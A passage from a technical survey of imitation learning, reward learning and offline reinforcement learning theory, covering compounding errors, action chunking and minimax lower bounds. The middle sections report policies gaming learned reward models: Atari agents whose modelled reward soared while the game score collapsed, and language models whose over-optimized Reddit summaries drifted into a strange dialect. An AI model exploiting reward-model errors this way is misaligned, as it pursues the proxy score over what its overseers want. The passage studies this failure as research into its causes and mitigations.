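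Realizability often fails in practice, for example when a small language model learns from a large one or a robot lacks some of the information its human demonstrator had. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that error can then grow with the horizon, H, again. They compare policies by squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how much two distributions over trajectories differ. In their example, some policy in the class is within ε² of the expert, but minimizing log loss selects one at a distance of order ε²H. If ε² is 0.0001 and a response has 1,000 tokens, the selected policy's distance is of order 0.1, compared with at most 0.0001 for the best policy.

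Any method, online or offline, that minimizes a sum of per-step losses has this weakness in the worst case. Another estimator avoids it in principle but is impractical to compute. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can remove the dependence on H for one simple family of sequence models.

Experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) support the same conclusion. In tasks where the learner sees only part of the state, the error of behavior cloning grew strongly with the horizon, while DAgger's grew less. Foster and colleagues had found little growth in similar tasks when the learner could represent the expert, so the mismatch between learner and expert is a likelier cause than a shortage of demonstrations.

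Noise in the expert's behaviour is worse still for cloning. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) suppose that at each of H steps the expert follows its intended policy with probability 1 − η and otherwise acts at random. The learner has to match the intended policy. With η = 0.05 and H = 100, only 0.6% of demonstrations are free of random actions. States that the intended policy reaches late in the task can therefore be very rare in the data, and the policy's coverage coefficient can be as high as 1/(1 − η)^H, or about 169. They prove that the number of demonstrations an offline learner needs can grow exponentially with H. If the learner can instead query the same noisy expert in the states the learner itself reaches, and knows how the noise behaves, a number that grows with H² is enough.

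Sriraman and colleagues tested this on small transformers trained to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate steps. Each token from the expert had a 20% chance of corruption, and everything after the first corrupted token was also noise. Cloning learned nothing from this expert, even after more than a million demonstrations. Neither did standard on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own responses and a teacher scores each token. Their variant, in which the student writes out its most probable response during training instead of a random sample, reached perfect accuracy. With a noise-free expert, plain cloning learned fastest.

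### Continuous actions

Most of these results count a mistake whenever the learner's action differs from the expert's. This count is useless for a steering angle, because a learned policy will almost never output the expert's exact angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which a learner gets within 1/n of the right action after n samples, but its rate of exact matches is zero. Theory for continuous actions therefore has to measure how far apart the actions are. A small average distance is a weaker guarantee than a small chance of any mistake, because the learner may be slightly off at every step.

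Simchowitz and colleagues prove that these small deviations can grow exponentially even in systems that look harmless. The expert is smooth and deterministic, the physics is smooth, and disturbances die out whether or not the expert is in control. In their family of problems, a learner can achieve a small error ε on the expert's states. But for any smooth policy that acts only on the current state, with at most a fixed kind of random noise, the family contains a problem on which the policy's error is at least of order 1.05^H · ε, up to a constant ceiling, when it runs by itself for H steps. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

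The proof uses pairs of systems that the learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. Each system has an expert that keeps it stable but would destabilize the other system. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would not imitate either expert. Any simple policy that imitates well on the demonstrations destabilizes one of the two systems, where its small errors grow at each step.

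The bound holds whatever method produced the policy, including offline reinforcement learning with a known cost function, because the cost is the same for every problem in the family. A perfectly accurate reward is therefore not enough to prevent this failure if the learner doesn't know the dynamics and can't collect more data.

Good coverage of the expert isn't enough either, because errors can compound even when the data come from the expert and the coverage coefficient is therefore 1, the best possible value. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) conclude that continuous control needs a stronger notion of coverage, and they analyse two remedies that don't require repeated queries to the expert. If the system is stable by itself, the policy can commit to several actions at a time, which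 is common in robotics and called action chunking. Disturbances then have time to die out before the policy reacts to them. If the system is unstable, no algorithm can avoid exponential error growth when learning from ordinary demonstrations, so the data have to change. Adding random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations pushes the system slightly off course and records how the expert corrects it. On a simulated running robot, adding enough noise worked about as well as more elaborate iterative methods.

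Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, attribute part of the benefit of action chunking to its use of older observations. An earlier state has accumulated less error, so it is closer to the training data. They prove that error can grow as 2^H for a policy that acts on the current state. If a policy instead acts on the state k steps ago and can predict the expert's actions that far ahead, the bound is of order (k + 1)^(H/k), which also holds for action chunking. These are worst cases. For a robot arm that moves almost directly to the commanded position, the growth is only of order H² when the policy acts on the current state and H²/k when it acts on the older one.

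On 90 simulated manipulation tasks, single-step policies succeeded 68.9% of the time, chunked policies 89.2% and delayed policies 94.0%. On a harder task of hanging up a tool, single-step policies scored 28.0%, chunked policies 75.2% and delayed policies 51.6%, so the delay did not explain all of the benefit of chunking. Some of the benefit is also unrelated to compounding errors, because human demonstrators pause, for instance before pulling a drawer, and a policy that depends only on the current state can't reproduce a pause of fixed length.

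*Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) shows that the low-level controller that carries out a robot's actions amplifies errors by an amount that depends on the controller's settings. The settings with the lowest validation loss may therefore not be the ones with the lowest failure rate.

### How far the parallel with reward optimization goes

In both behavior cloning and reward optimization, training measures error on one distribution, but the policy's performance depends on the error on another.

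With known transitions, the bound for a reward optimizer grows only linearly with the horizon, while the basic cloning bound, εH², grows quadratically, but only the reward optimizer's bound contains the coverage coefficient of the optimized policy. Cloning error measures what the policy does, so when actions are discrete, a small error keeps the policy on the expert's path most of the time, at least at first. Reward error measures the accuracy of a function that the optimizer later maximizes, and a small value does not restrict the policy in this way.

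The difference is clearest with only one step, where the cloning bound is ε. An imitator that makes a mistake 0.1% of the time therefore loses at most 0.001. In the two-action example, the reward model's average error was also 0.001, but optimizing r̂ earned nothing. Copying the behaviour in the dataset would have earned 0.8991 on average.

An imitator drifts away from the data by accident, but a reward optimizer searches for high scores and so finds the places where the model overestimates. Suppose a reward model ranks one worthless action above 999 others. An imitator that picks a random action once in 1,000 decisions takes the worthless one about once in a million decisions, while the optimizer takes it every time. Imitation errors also need time to compound, and a competent policy can sometimes recover before they do, whereas the optimizer can fail even in a one-step task, where there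 is no chance to recover.

This affects how well DAgger's remedy carries over to reward models. Refitting an imitator to the expert's corrections does not steer it toward states where the new fit is poor. But when a reward model is refitted to labels on the optimized policy's outputs, optimizing against it again searches for whatever errors remain.

In language models, the failure that applies depends partly on what counts as a step. In cloning, each token is an action, so a 1,000-token response has a horizon of 1,000 and an early error can affect every later token. When a reward model scores the finished response, the whole response is a single action.

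Imitation aims at most to match the expert. Learning from rewards can find better behaviour than any in the data, but it can take far more experience. Rajaraman and colleagues compare the best achievable rates for the two. Ignoring constants, their formulas imply that with 100 steps per episode, ten actions per state and a target regret of 1 out of a possible 100, learning from rewards takes about a thousand times as many episodes as learning from an expert. Even this setting favours learning from rewards, because the learner observes true rewards as it explores and has no reward model whose errors it could exploit. Offline datasets that consist mostly of expert behaviour but also record rewards fall between these two cases.

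## From 2017: policies trained on learned rewards, and where they failed

From 2017, researchers used learned rewards to train neural networks to do things that nobody could easily demonstrate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people compare pairs of video clips one to two seconds long. They fitted a reward model to these comparisons while training a policy to maximise the predicted reward. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips. The paper also reports an early case of a learned reward failing because its data came from the wrong behaviour.

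### Labels from early training only

Christiano and colleagues normally collected new comparisons throughout training, which showed the policy's current behavior. In one variant, they collected all the comparisons at the beginning. A program with access to the true reward supplied the labels, 700 for each robotics task and 5,500 for most of the Atari games. The resulting policies did poorly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long, repetitive volleys.

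Christiano and colleagues blame the changing occupancy measure. The early data captured only part of the true reward, and the policy then maximized that part. A beginner at Pong rarely scores, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and few won ones. Labeller error can't be the cause, because the program that labelled the clips made no mistakes. Limited capacity is also unlikely, since the standard method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on Pong with 3,300 labels spread over training. The failure therefore came almost entirely from the early data's poor coverage.

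### Freezing a reward model that worked

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested whether a finished reward model could train a new agent. They first trained agents on nine Atari games, using expert demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons labelled by a program with access to the game score. For each game, they then froze the reward model from the best run and trained a new agent on it for 50 million steps.

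The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained the normal way, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. The modelled reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour whose reward the model overestimated. When labelling continued during training, such behaviour soon appeared in the comparisons, and the next version of the reward model assigned it a lower reward.

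Ibarz and colleagues list four possible reasons for a low score: the reward model fails to fit its data, the agent fails to maximize the modelled reward, the labeller makes mistakes, or the labeller wants something other than a high score. The frozen runs used exact labels, which rules out the last two, and the modelled reward rose, which shows that the agent was maximizing it successfully. The reward model's fit was also close to the best possible in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, although in Hero its loss was 50% to 100% above the lower bound.

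That leaves errors outside the labelled data, which covered less than 1% of the original agent's experience. Comparisons also record only which clip is better, not by how much, so rewards of 10 and 11 produce the same label as rewards of 10 and 100. The reward models were also imprecise about when a reward occurred, and agents could exploit this in some games. Both weaknesses come partly from the form of the labels, so collecting labels from other clips would not necessarily remove them.

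Human labellers made mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons, but these did serious harm only in Montezuma's Revenge. In that game, labellers also penalized deaths, which the official score does not, and the agent became passive.

### Why a fresh policy can fail where the first one succeeded

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues focus on the test with frozen rewards, which took up half a page in Ibarz and colleagues' paper. They train a policy alongside the reward model and call it the sampler, because it generates the clips for comparison. They then freeze the reward model and use it to train a new, randomly initialized policy, which they call the relearner.

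Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward mostly for running forward. Each reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons. They varied only how long the sampler trained between rounds of labelling, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting, they fitted ten reward models and trained five relearners on each, making 50 relearners per setting.

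With more training, the samplers improved but the relearners got worse. In the 8-million-step dataset McKinney and colleagues examined, nearly all the clips came from high-reward behaviour, while a 1-million-step dataset covered the whole range of rewards more evenly. They suggest that a reward model fitted mostly to good running is a poor guide for a policy that hasn't yet learned to run.

The sampler did not have this problem because, at each stage, it needed accurate scores only near its current behaviour, and recent comparisons provided them. If later fitting spoiled the scores of clumsy movements, the sampler was unaffected because it no longer made those movements, whereas a relearner starts with them.

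The regret bound doesn't capture this, because it involves only π* and π̂ and assumes the optimizer finds the policy with the highest modelled reward. A real optimizer improves its policy step by step and can get stuck if r̂ is misleading along the way, even if r̂ ranks the best policies correctly. So a reward model for training from scratch also needs data on the mediocre policies the learner passes through. The HalfCheetah relearners may have failed for this reason, but the results are also consistent with their having exploited overestimates.

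In a second experiment, McKinney and colleagues removed the ambiguity by computing a near-optimal policy for the learned reward directly instead of training one. The environment was a 20-by-20 grid divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap, and the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. With a single neural network as the reward model, some relearners did substantially better than their samplers, but almost as many did substantially worse and earned close to nothing.

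The samplers had spent most of their time in the inner room, so the networks had little data on the outer room and gave some of its cells spuriously high rewards. If the highest of these exceeds every reward in the inner room, the best policy under r̂ is to go to that cell and stay there, like picking b in the two-action example. If 1% of the data fell in the outer room, spread evenly over 200 cells, a policy that settled in one of them would have a coverage coefficient of 20,000.

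Averaging the outputs of five networks fixed the problem. Different networks rarely overrate the same cell by the same amount, so averaging reduced the largest overestimates, and every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same with one network or five, so a developer who tested only the sampler, the policy trained alongside the reward model, could not have told whether the reward model was safe to reuse.

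Poor coverage is the main cause of the results in both experiments, together with the way neural networks fill gaps in their data. Limited capacity cannot explain either result, because HalfCheetah's reward is essentially a linear function of the network's inputs, and in the grid the network could give every cell its own score. The simulated labels were noisy but not systematically biased, since they favoured the better clip more strongly the larger its advantage.

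In a smaller grid of 10 by 10 cells, longer sampler training did not make the relearners do worse, even though the learned reward moved further from the true one in EPIC distance after 400,000 steps. EPIC distance is an average difference between two reward functions that ignores differences in scale and certain others that can't change the optimal policy. McKinney and colleagues also caution that their tasks are simple and that the Atari failures may have a different cause.

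*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the relearning test to a method that uses feedback to correct a faulty reward function. New policies were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in glucose monitoring, policies performed worse when they were trained for many more steps than during the repair. The paper recommends retraining for the same number of steps. In effect, this means trusting the reward only with an optimizer about as thorough as the one used to build it.

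### Summaries optimized too hard

The same problem appeared in language models when Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained them to summarize Reddit posts (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). Their method worked well with moderate optimization. Labellers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model about ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries.

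The researchers trained several policies against an earlier reward model to see how far optimization could go, and had labellers compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. They measured each policy's distance from its starting point by the KL divergence, the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own responses. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

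At a KL divergence of 250, the summaries still conveyed the rough gist of each post but were written in a strange dialect. All eight published examples contain a run of three question marks, the phrase "negatively effecting" and the word "pls".

KL divergence gives a lower limit on the coverage coefficient. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so if D is the reference policy,

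C_avg(π) ≥ e^KL.

The reward model was trained on about 47,000 comparisons. Only about a fifth included a summary from an optimized policy, and none of those policies had a KL divergence above 3.2. At 3.2 the coefficient is at least 25, whereas at 250 it is more than 10^108. Such ratios exaggerate the difficulty for text, but the later policy was clearly far outside the data.

Stiennon and colleagues mention both limited capacity and a small, narrow set of comparisons as causes, but their experiment does not separate the two. Labeller error is a less likely cause. Labellers agreed with one another on only 72% of the training comparisons, but they rated the strange summaries poorly once they saw them, and the training data had contained nothing similar.

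The reward model was also less accurate on outputs from a more mildly optimized policy, though coverage explains only part of the drop. The larger, 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labellers on 69.7% of pairs from a supervised model and 62.3% of pairs from a policy trained on learned rewards. But agreement among the labellers also fell, from 70.8% to 60.4%, so the second set of pairs was probably harder to judge.

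### Measuring the fall with a known true reward

Human judgments are too expensive to map this decline in detail. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. They labelled the response with the higher gold score as preferred in each of 100,000 pairs, and held out a tenth of the pairs for testing. They then fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and trained a policy against each.

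The gold reward first rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that during reinforcement learning the gain in gold reward closely followed

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is back to zero at e times that distance. A policy that trains until its KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak has therefore lost everything it gained. The formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

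Larger reward models had about the same α but a smaller β, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. More data also helped beyond about 2,000 comparisons. Four times as much new data improved results substantially, but going over the same data four times made no difference. A larger policy gained less from optimization but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Penalizing KL divergence had the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

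This experiment has no labeller error, since the gold model is the truth by definition. Random error in r̂ can't explain the fall by itself either. Suppose r̂ is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Then, on average, half of any increase in r̂ is an increase in the true reward, so the true reward still rises.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to errors outside the training distribution. They infer this from the shape of the curve, but it fits the rest of the evidence. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. The reward model's size also affects how well it extrapolates, since β shrank as the reward models grew even though they all learned from the same amount of data.

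They also found weak evidence that reward models with the same held-out loss withstand optimization equally well, regardless of model size or the amount of training data. This is consistent with the coverage bounds if the training distribution and the amount of optimization stay the same.

### Later models and more data

The decline also occurs in newer methods called direct alignment algorithms, which fit the policy to human preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments standing in for the true reward. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the curve remains uncertain.

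Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with newer models and asked how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, M. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and they fitted Qwen3 reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to its labels. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and tested on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. They picked the highest-scoring of N responses or gave high-scoring responses more weight, rather than training a policy.

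The peak gain in true reward grew very slowly, roughly with √(log M). For the smallest reward model, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak. Growth proportional to log M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, while growth proportional to M explained 57.1%.

Their theoretical explanation is about coverage. They model true rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, so a comparison provides no information about responses outside it. Any response that was never compared is then worth only the average, whatever score r̂ gives it. They prove that the gain of any policy with KL divergence K is at most

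σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p = 1 and K is large, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises this ceiling by only 37%. The formula also implies that K should grow in step with log(pM). A larger K adds nothing to the ceiling and risks exploiting errors in r̂.

The pattern held for all three sizes of reward model. It also held when random noise changed a third of the labels, though the fit was slightly looser. So neither capacity nor labeller error seems to explain the slow growth. However, the match with the theory is only suggestive, because real responses share features and most of the added data was new prompts rather than new responses to the same prompts.

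Aouad and colleagues leave policy training and human preferences to future work. Picking the best of 8,192 responses corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8, compared with 250 for the most heavily optimized summaries in 2020. Their results therefore describe the peak the true reward can reach but not how far it falls if training continues.

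## From 2019: lower bounds for learning from fixed data

A better algorithm might have avoided the failures in Atari games and summarization. Theorists prove minimax lower bounds to find out what no algorithm can avoid. Such a bound states that, for a given class of problems and amount of data, every algorithm has at least a certain regret on some problem in the class, however much computing power it uses. This is stronger than a counterexample to one method. Researchers had known since the 1990s that common value-learning methods can diverge on problems with only a few states, but this didn't rule out that another method would work.

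### Two problems that look alike

The usual proof constructs two problems that produce nearly the same data but need different policies. In the smallest case, there is one state with two actions, a and b, and the data contain only a, which always gives a reward of 0.5. The reward for b is 1 in one problem and 0 in the other. The dataset is the same in both, so any algorithm must pick b with the same probability q in both. Its expected regret is 0.5 · (1 − q) if b's reward is 1 and 0.5 · q if it is 0, and the larger of these is at least 0.25, no matter how many samples of a the dataset contains.

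If b has a small probability p in the data, the chance that n draws contain no b is (1 − p)^n, and in that case the algorithm can only guess. Its worst-case regret is therefore at least 0.25 · (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.001, this is about 0.09 after 1,000 draws and 0.002 after 5,000. The algorithm needs on the order of 1/p draws, and 1/p is also the coverage coefficient of a policy that always plays b. *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data* (Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2024) uses the same argument for a state whose reward is either +1 or −1. Determining the sign of the reward takes at least C samples on average, where C is the coverage coefficient of the policy under evaluation.

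Harder constructions use two problems whose data differ slightly. Let TV be the total variation distance between the two distributions over datasets, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if a dataset always reveals which problem produced it. If the wrong choice costs Δ in either problem, then

worst-case regret ≥ (Δ/2) · (1 − TV).

In the example, Δ is 0.5 and TV is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which gives the same bound as before.

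An algorithm that always picks a loses nothing if b gives no reward, but loses 0.5 if b gives a reward of 1. Caution therefore can't guarantee low regret against the best policy, though it can against policies that the data cover. The pessimistic algorithms developed from 2020 aim for this weaker guarantee, and some come close to the best possible rate.

### When no dataset is good enough

Chen and Jiang regard failures caused by a dataset that omits an important action as trivial, because someone could have collected better data. They proved that no algorithm can always succeed, even with the most favourable data distribution possible.

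The construction is a tree in which each action leads to a different branch, so |A| actions and H steps give |A|^H leaves. Each leaf gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise, except for one leaf where the probability of a reward is 1/2 + ε. Finding that leaf takes on the order of |A|^H/ε² samples, even for an algorithm that can explore the tree freely. Learning from a fixed dataset can't take fewer, because the tree's layout is known and an exploring algorithm could reproduce any dataset by visiting the same leaves. With two actions, 30 steps and ε = 0.1, the tree has about a billion leaves and the search takes on the order of 100 billion samples.

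The difficulty comes from coverage, not from an overly rich class of functions. There is one candidate value function per leaf, and sample requirements in learning theory normally grow with the logarithm of the number of candidates. That logarithm is only about 21 here. Coverage is poor because the leaves' probabilities in the data add up to at most one, so some leaf has probability at most 2^−30. Some policy always goes to that leaf, so the all-policy coverage coefficient is at least 2^30 for every possible dataset.

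So whether good coverage is possible depends on the environment as well as the data. Chen and Jiang also describe environments that allow it. Suppose a robot has four actions and a camera that can produce an unlimited number of images, but the images depend only on which of 100 positions the robot is in. Then some data distribution has a coefficient of 400, regardless of the number of images.

### Closure under Bellman updates

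Chen and Jiang also asked whether good coverage would be enough if the fitted class contained the true function (realizability). The difficulty is that in tasks with many steps, most methods fit long-run values. The value Q*(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The data contain only immediate rewards and next states, so the method has to construct its own regression targets. For a recorded transition from (s, a) to s′ with reward r, the target is

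r + γ · max over a′ of f(s′, a′),

where f is the current estimate of Q*. Averaging the target over the possible next states gives a new function of s and a, the Bellman update of f. Fitted Q-iteration, a standard method, fits a function to these targets, puts it in place of f and repeats.

The update leaves Q* unchanged, so realizability would be enough if f were already Q*. But the early estimates are wrong, and the updates of wrong estimates may lie outside the class. The usual remedy is to assume Bellman completeness, which means that the class contains the update of every function in it. Given completeness and an all-policy coverage coefficient of C, Chen and Jiang prove that fitted Q-iteration needs on the order of

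C · ln(|F|/δ) / (ε² · (1 − γ)⁴)

samples to bring regret below a fraction ε of the largest possible value, where |F| is the number of functions in the class.

Completeness is an awkward assumption because enlarging a function class can break it, so a larger neural network is not automatically safer. Adding a function to a class preserves realizability, but it can break completeness if the new function's update is not in the enlarged class.

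Searching directly for a function that agrees with its own targets avoids the assumption, but is biased when the next state is random. The targets then vary by chance, and the search unfairly penalizes functions whose values differ a lot between the possible next states, no matter how much data there is. Chen and Jiang conjectured that no algorithm can succeed with coverage and realizability alone, but they could not prove it.

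### How errors grow over the horizon

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, proved a related result using a weaker kind of coverage. They describe each state-action pair by d numerical features and assume that every policy's long-run value is a weighted sum of these features. The data cover every direction in feature space equally, which is the best possible coverage of this kind. If the task has one step, ordinary least squares recovers the weights accurately. They prove that if it has H steps, estimating the value of a given policy to within a constant error can take on the order of (d/2)^H samples.

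Let m = d/2. Each step of their problem has m ordinary states and one special state. From any state, one action leads to the next step's special state, and the other leads to the next step's state with the same number. The data contain only ordinary states, with both actions equally common.

The special state's feature vector is the sum of the m ordinary states' vectors for the first action, divided by √m so that it has length one. If the first action has value v in each ordinary state, the special state therefore has value m · v/√m = √m · v. One step earlier, the first action leads from each ordinary state to this special state, so its value in those ordinary states is √m · v, and the special state at that earlier step has value √m · √m · v = m · v. Values grow by a factor of √m with each step back from the end.

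The only informative rewards in the data come from the ordinary states of the last step. They are +1 or −1, with an average of either 0 or m^(−H/2). Multiplying that average by √m a total of H times gives the value of the first special state, which is 0 in one case and 1 in the other. To tell the cases apart, the algorithm has to detect an average reward of m^(−H/2), which requires on the order of m^H samples.

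With eight features, m is 4 and values double at each step. For a task of 20 steps, the average reward to detect is about one millionth, which takes on the order of a trillion samples. Errors also double at each step, so an error of 0.001 in the final values exceeds 1 after ten steps. Wang and colleagues point out that the errors of the standard least-squares method average out to zero over many datasets in this setting, but their variance grows exponentially with the horizon.

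The same difficulty affects the choice of a policy. If the first action is a choice between a guaranteed 0.5 and entering this problem, the better option depends on whether the problem is worth 0 or 1.

The growth is slower if the policy stays closer to the data. Wang and colleagues measure the shift at each step by a factor of at least 1, which compares the features at the policy's next step with those in the data. Their bound on the squared error contains the product of these factors. If each is 1.1, the product over 100 steps is nearly 14,000, so small shifts can compound into a large one. A version of Bellman completeness for the policy under evaluation also prevents exponential growth. This condition fails in their construction because updating a slightly wrong linear estimate generally produces a nonlinear one.

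This result did not settle Chen and Jiang's conjecture. The special states never occur in the data, so the coverage coefficient is infinite.

### Data that cover too much

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*. Their problems have two actions, an all-policy coverage coefficient of at most 16, and a class of just two candidate functions, one of which gives the true long-run value of every policy. The number of samples needed still grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states.

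Only the agent's first choice matters. It can take a safe action with a known reward, or it can gamble. There are many middle states, and the gamble leads to a random one from a subset called the planted states. Planted states lead either to X, which gives a reward of 1 at every later step, or to Y, which gives no reward. The remaining middle states, which no policy can reach, lead to either Z or Y. The safe action is worth as much as a 3/8 chance of reaching X.

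There are two versions of the problem:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of middle states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a planted state leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unplanted state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward at Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Share of middle-state data leading to X | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Share of middle-state data leading to Z | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Share of middle-state data leading to Y | 1/2 | 1/2 |
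| Better first action | Safe action | Gamble |

The data sample all middle states equally, so X, Y and Z appear equally often in both versions. The reward at Z would reveal the version, but the data never include a step taken from Z. Omitting these steps doesn't worsen the coverage coefficient, because no policy can reach Z. The candidate value functions don't reveal the version either, because all middle states in a given version have the same value, whether planted or not.

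An algorithm could learn something by seeing the same middle state several times, since only a planted state leads to X. But with enough states, almost every middle state in the dataset appears only once. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that with fewer than about S^(1/3) samples, up to a constant, every algorithm has a regret of order 1/(1 − γ), a fixed fraction of the largest possible value, on some problem in the family. Because the constant is small, their proof for 10^15 states rules out success only up to about 5,000 samples. But the number of samples required keeps growing with S even when the coverage coefficient, the horizon and the number of candidate functions stay fixed, and S has no practical limit if the states are camera images.

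They call the cause over-coverage. The data include unplanted states that no policy can reach, and these obscure how the planted states behave. If the data contained only planted middle states, the share leading to X would be 1/4 or 1/2, and a few dozen samples would be enough to tell which. An agent that could act for itself would get those samples by trying the gamble.

Bellman completeness rules out this construction. Updating version 1's value function with version 2's transitions gives planted states three times the value of unplanted ones, so a complete class would need a separate function for every possible set of planted states. The logarithm of the number of such sets grows in proportion to S, which would account for the large sample requirement.

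Data collected by running policies can't contain unreachable states, so Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove a second bound for data from a mixture of policies. They replace Z with another layer of planted and unplanted states, and repeat this many times. Every state is now reachable, but the probability of reaching the revealing reward at the end halves with each layer, so the data almost never contain it. The data also give the unplanted states more weight than policies give them at the corresponding step. The number of samples needed is then at least on the order of the smallest of three quantities: S^(1/3) divided by a logarithmic factor, 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1 − γ)). With enough states, this number is exponential in either the coverage coefficient or the effective horizon.

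### Assumptions that make learning possible again

The datasets in these constructions consist of separate transitions, and Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues left open whether complete trajectories would help. The answer depends on how many policies' value functions the class can represent. Jia and colleagues assume only that the class contains the value function of the evaluated policy. They prove that evaluation can then require a number of trajectories exponential in H, even though the coverage coefficient grows only as H³.

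They explain that an algorithm can't distinguish states to which every candidate function gives the same value. If almost every state appears only once in the data, the algorithm has to merge such states. The coverage coefficient of the merged process is then the one that matters, and it can be exponentially larger than the original's. In their example, the policy actually leaves two rarely sampled states within two steps, but after merging it appears to stay there at each step with probability at least (H − 1)/(H + 2).

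*Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári, 2024) assumes instead that the values of all policies are linear in d known features. The number of complete trajectories needed for a regret of ε is then of order C⁴H⁷d⁴/ε², up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of states. The method skips states where the choice of action hardly matters, which leaves a process that is much easier to model. Complete trajectories make this possible because the algorithm can add up the rewards along each skipped stretch. For two features, three steps (H = 3) and a coefficient C of 16, the formula gives about 2 billion/ε² trajectories, so the result shows only that learning is possible in principle. The paper also leaves open whether any algorithm can achieve this bound with a reasonable amount of computation.

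Other results need the data to cover only one good policy. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability*, Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2022) treat the ratio d^π/D, whose maximum is the coverage coefficient, as a second function to learn. They assume that one function class contains this ratio for a good policy and another contains the corresponding value function, both defined for an objective that penalizes departures from the data. This assumption excludes the planted-state problem because the ratio there is zero on unplanted states, so the class of ratios would again have to list every possible planted set.

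A small example by Zhan and colleagues shows why the penalty is needed. From a starting state, the left action leads to a state that pays 1. The right action leads to a state that is missing from the data, where only one of two actions pays 1. Both initial actions have an optimal value of 1, so a method that compares optimal values may go right and then have to guess. The penalty rules out the right action because it leads to a state missing from the data.

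Bellman completeness can also replace all-policy coverage, at least for linear functions. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give an efficient algorithm for the case where the Bellman update of every linear function is linear. The algorithm does nearly as well as any policy whose features the data cover. If updates can miss the linear class by up to ε, regret grows with √ε, so an ε of 0.0001 can add regret on the order of 0.01. When the data cover everything, regret grows only in proportion to ε. Golowich and Moitra prove that no algorithm can improve on the square root in general, even with two features and two steps. Their proof compares the algorithm with a well-covered policy that is not optimal, and it is still unknown whether the same limit holds against the optimal policy.

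For general function classes, completeness and coverage of the optimal policy are not enough. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, prove this with four candidate functions and a coverage coefficient of at most 2. One of two initial actions has a slightly higher average reward, by Δ, and eventually leads to a state where the action seen in the data gives a reward of 1. The other leads to a state where the seen action gives a reward of 0, one of two unseen actions gives 1, and the other gives −2. Both states have an optimal value of 1, but only the first is safe for an algorithm that doesn't know which unseen action is which.

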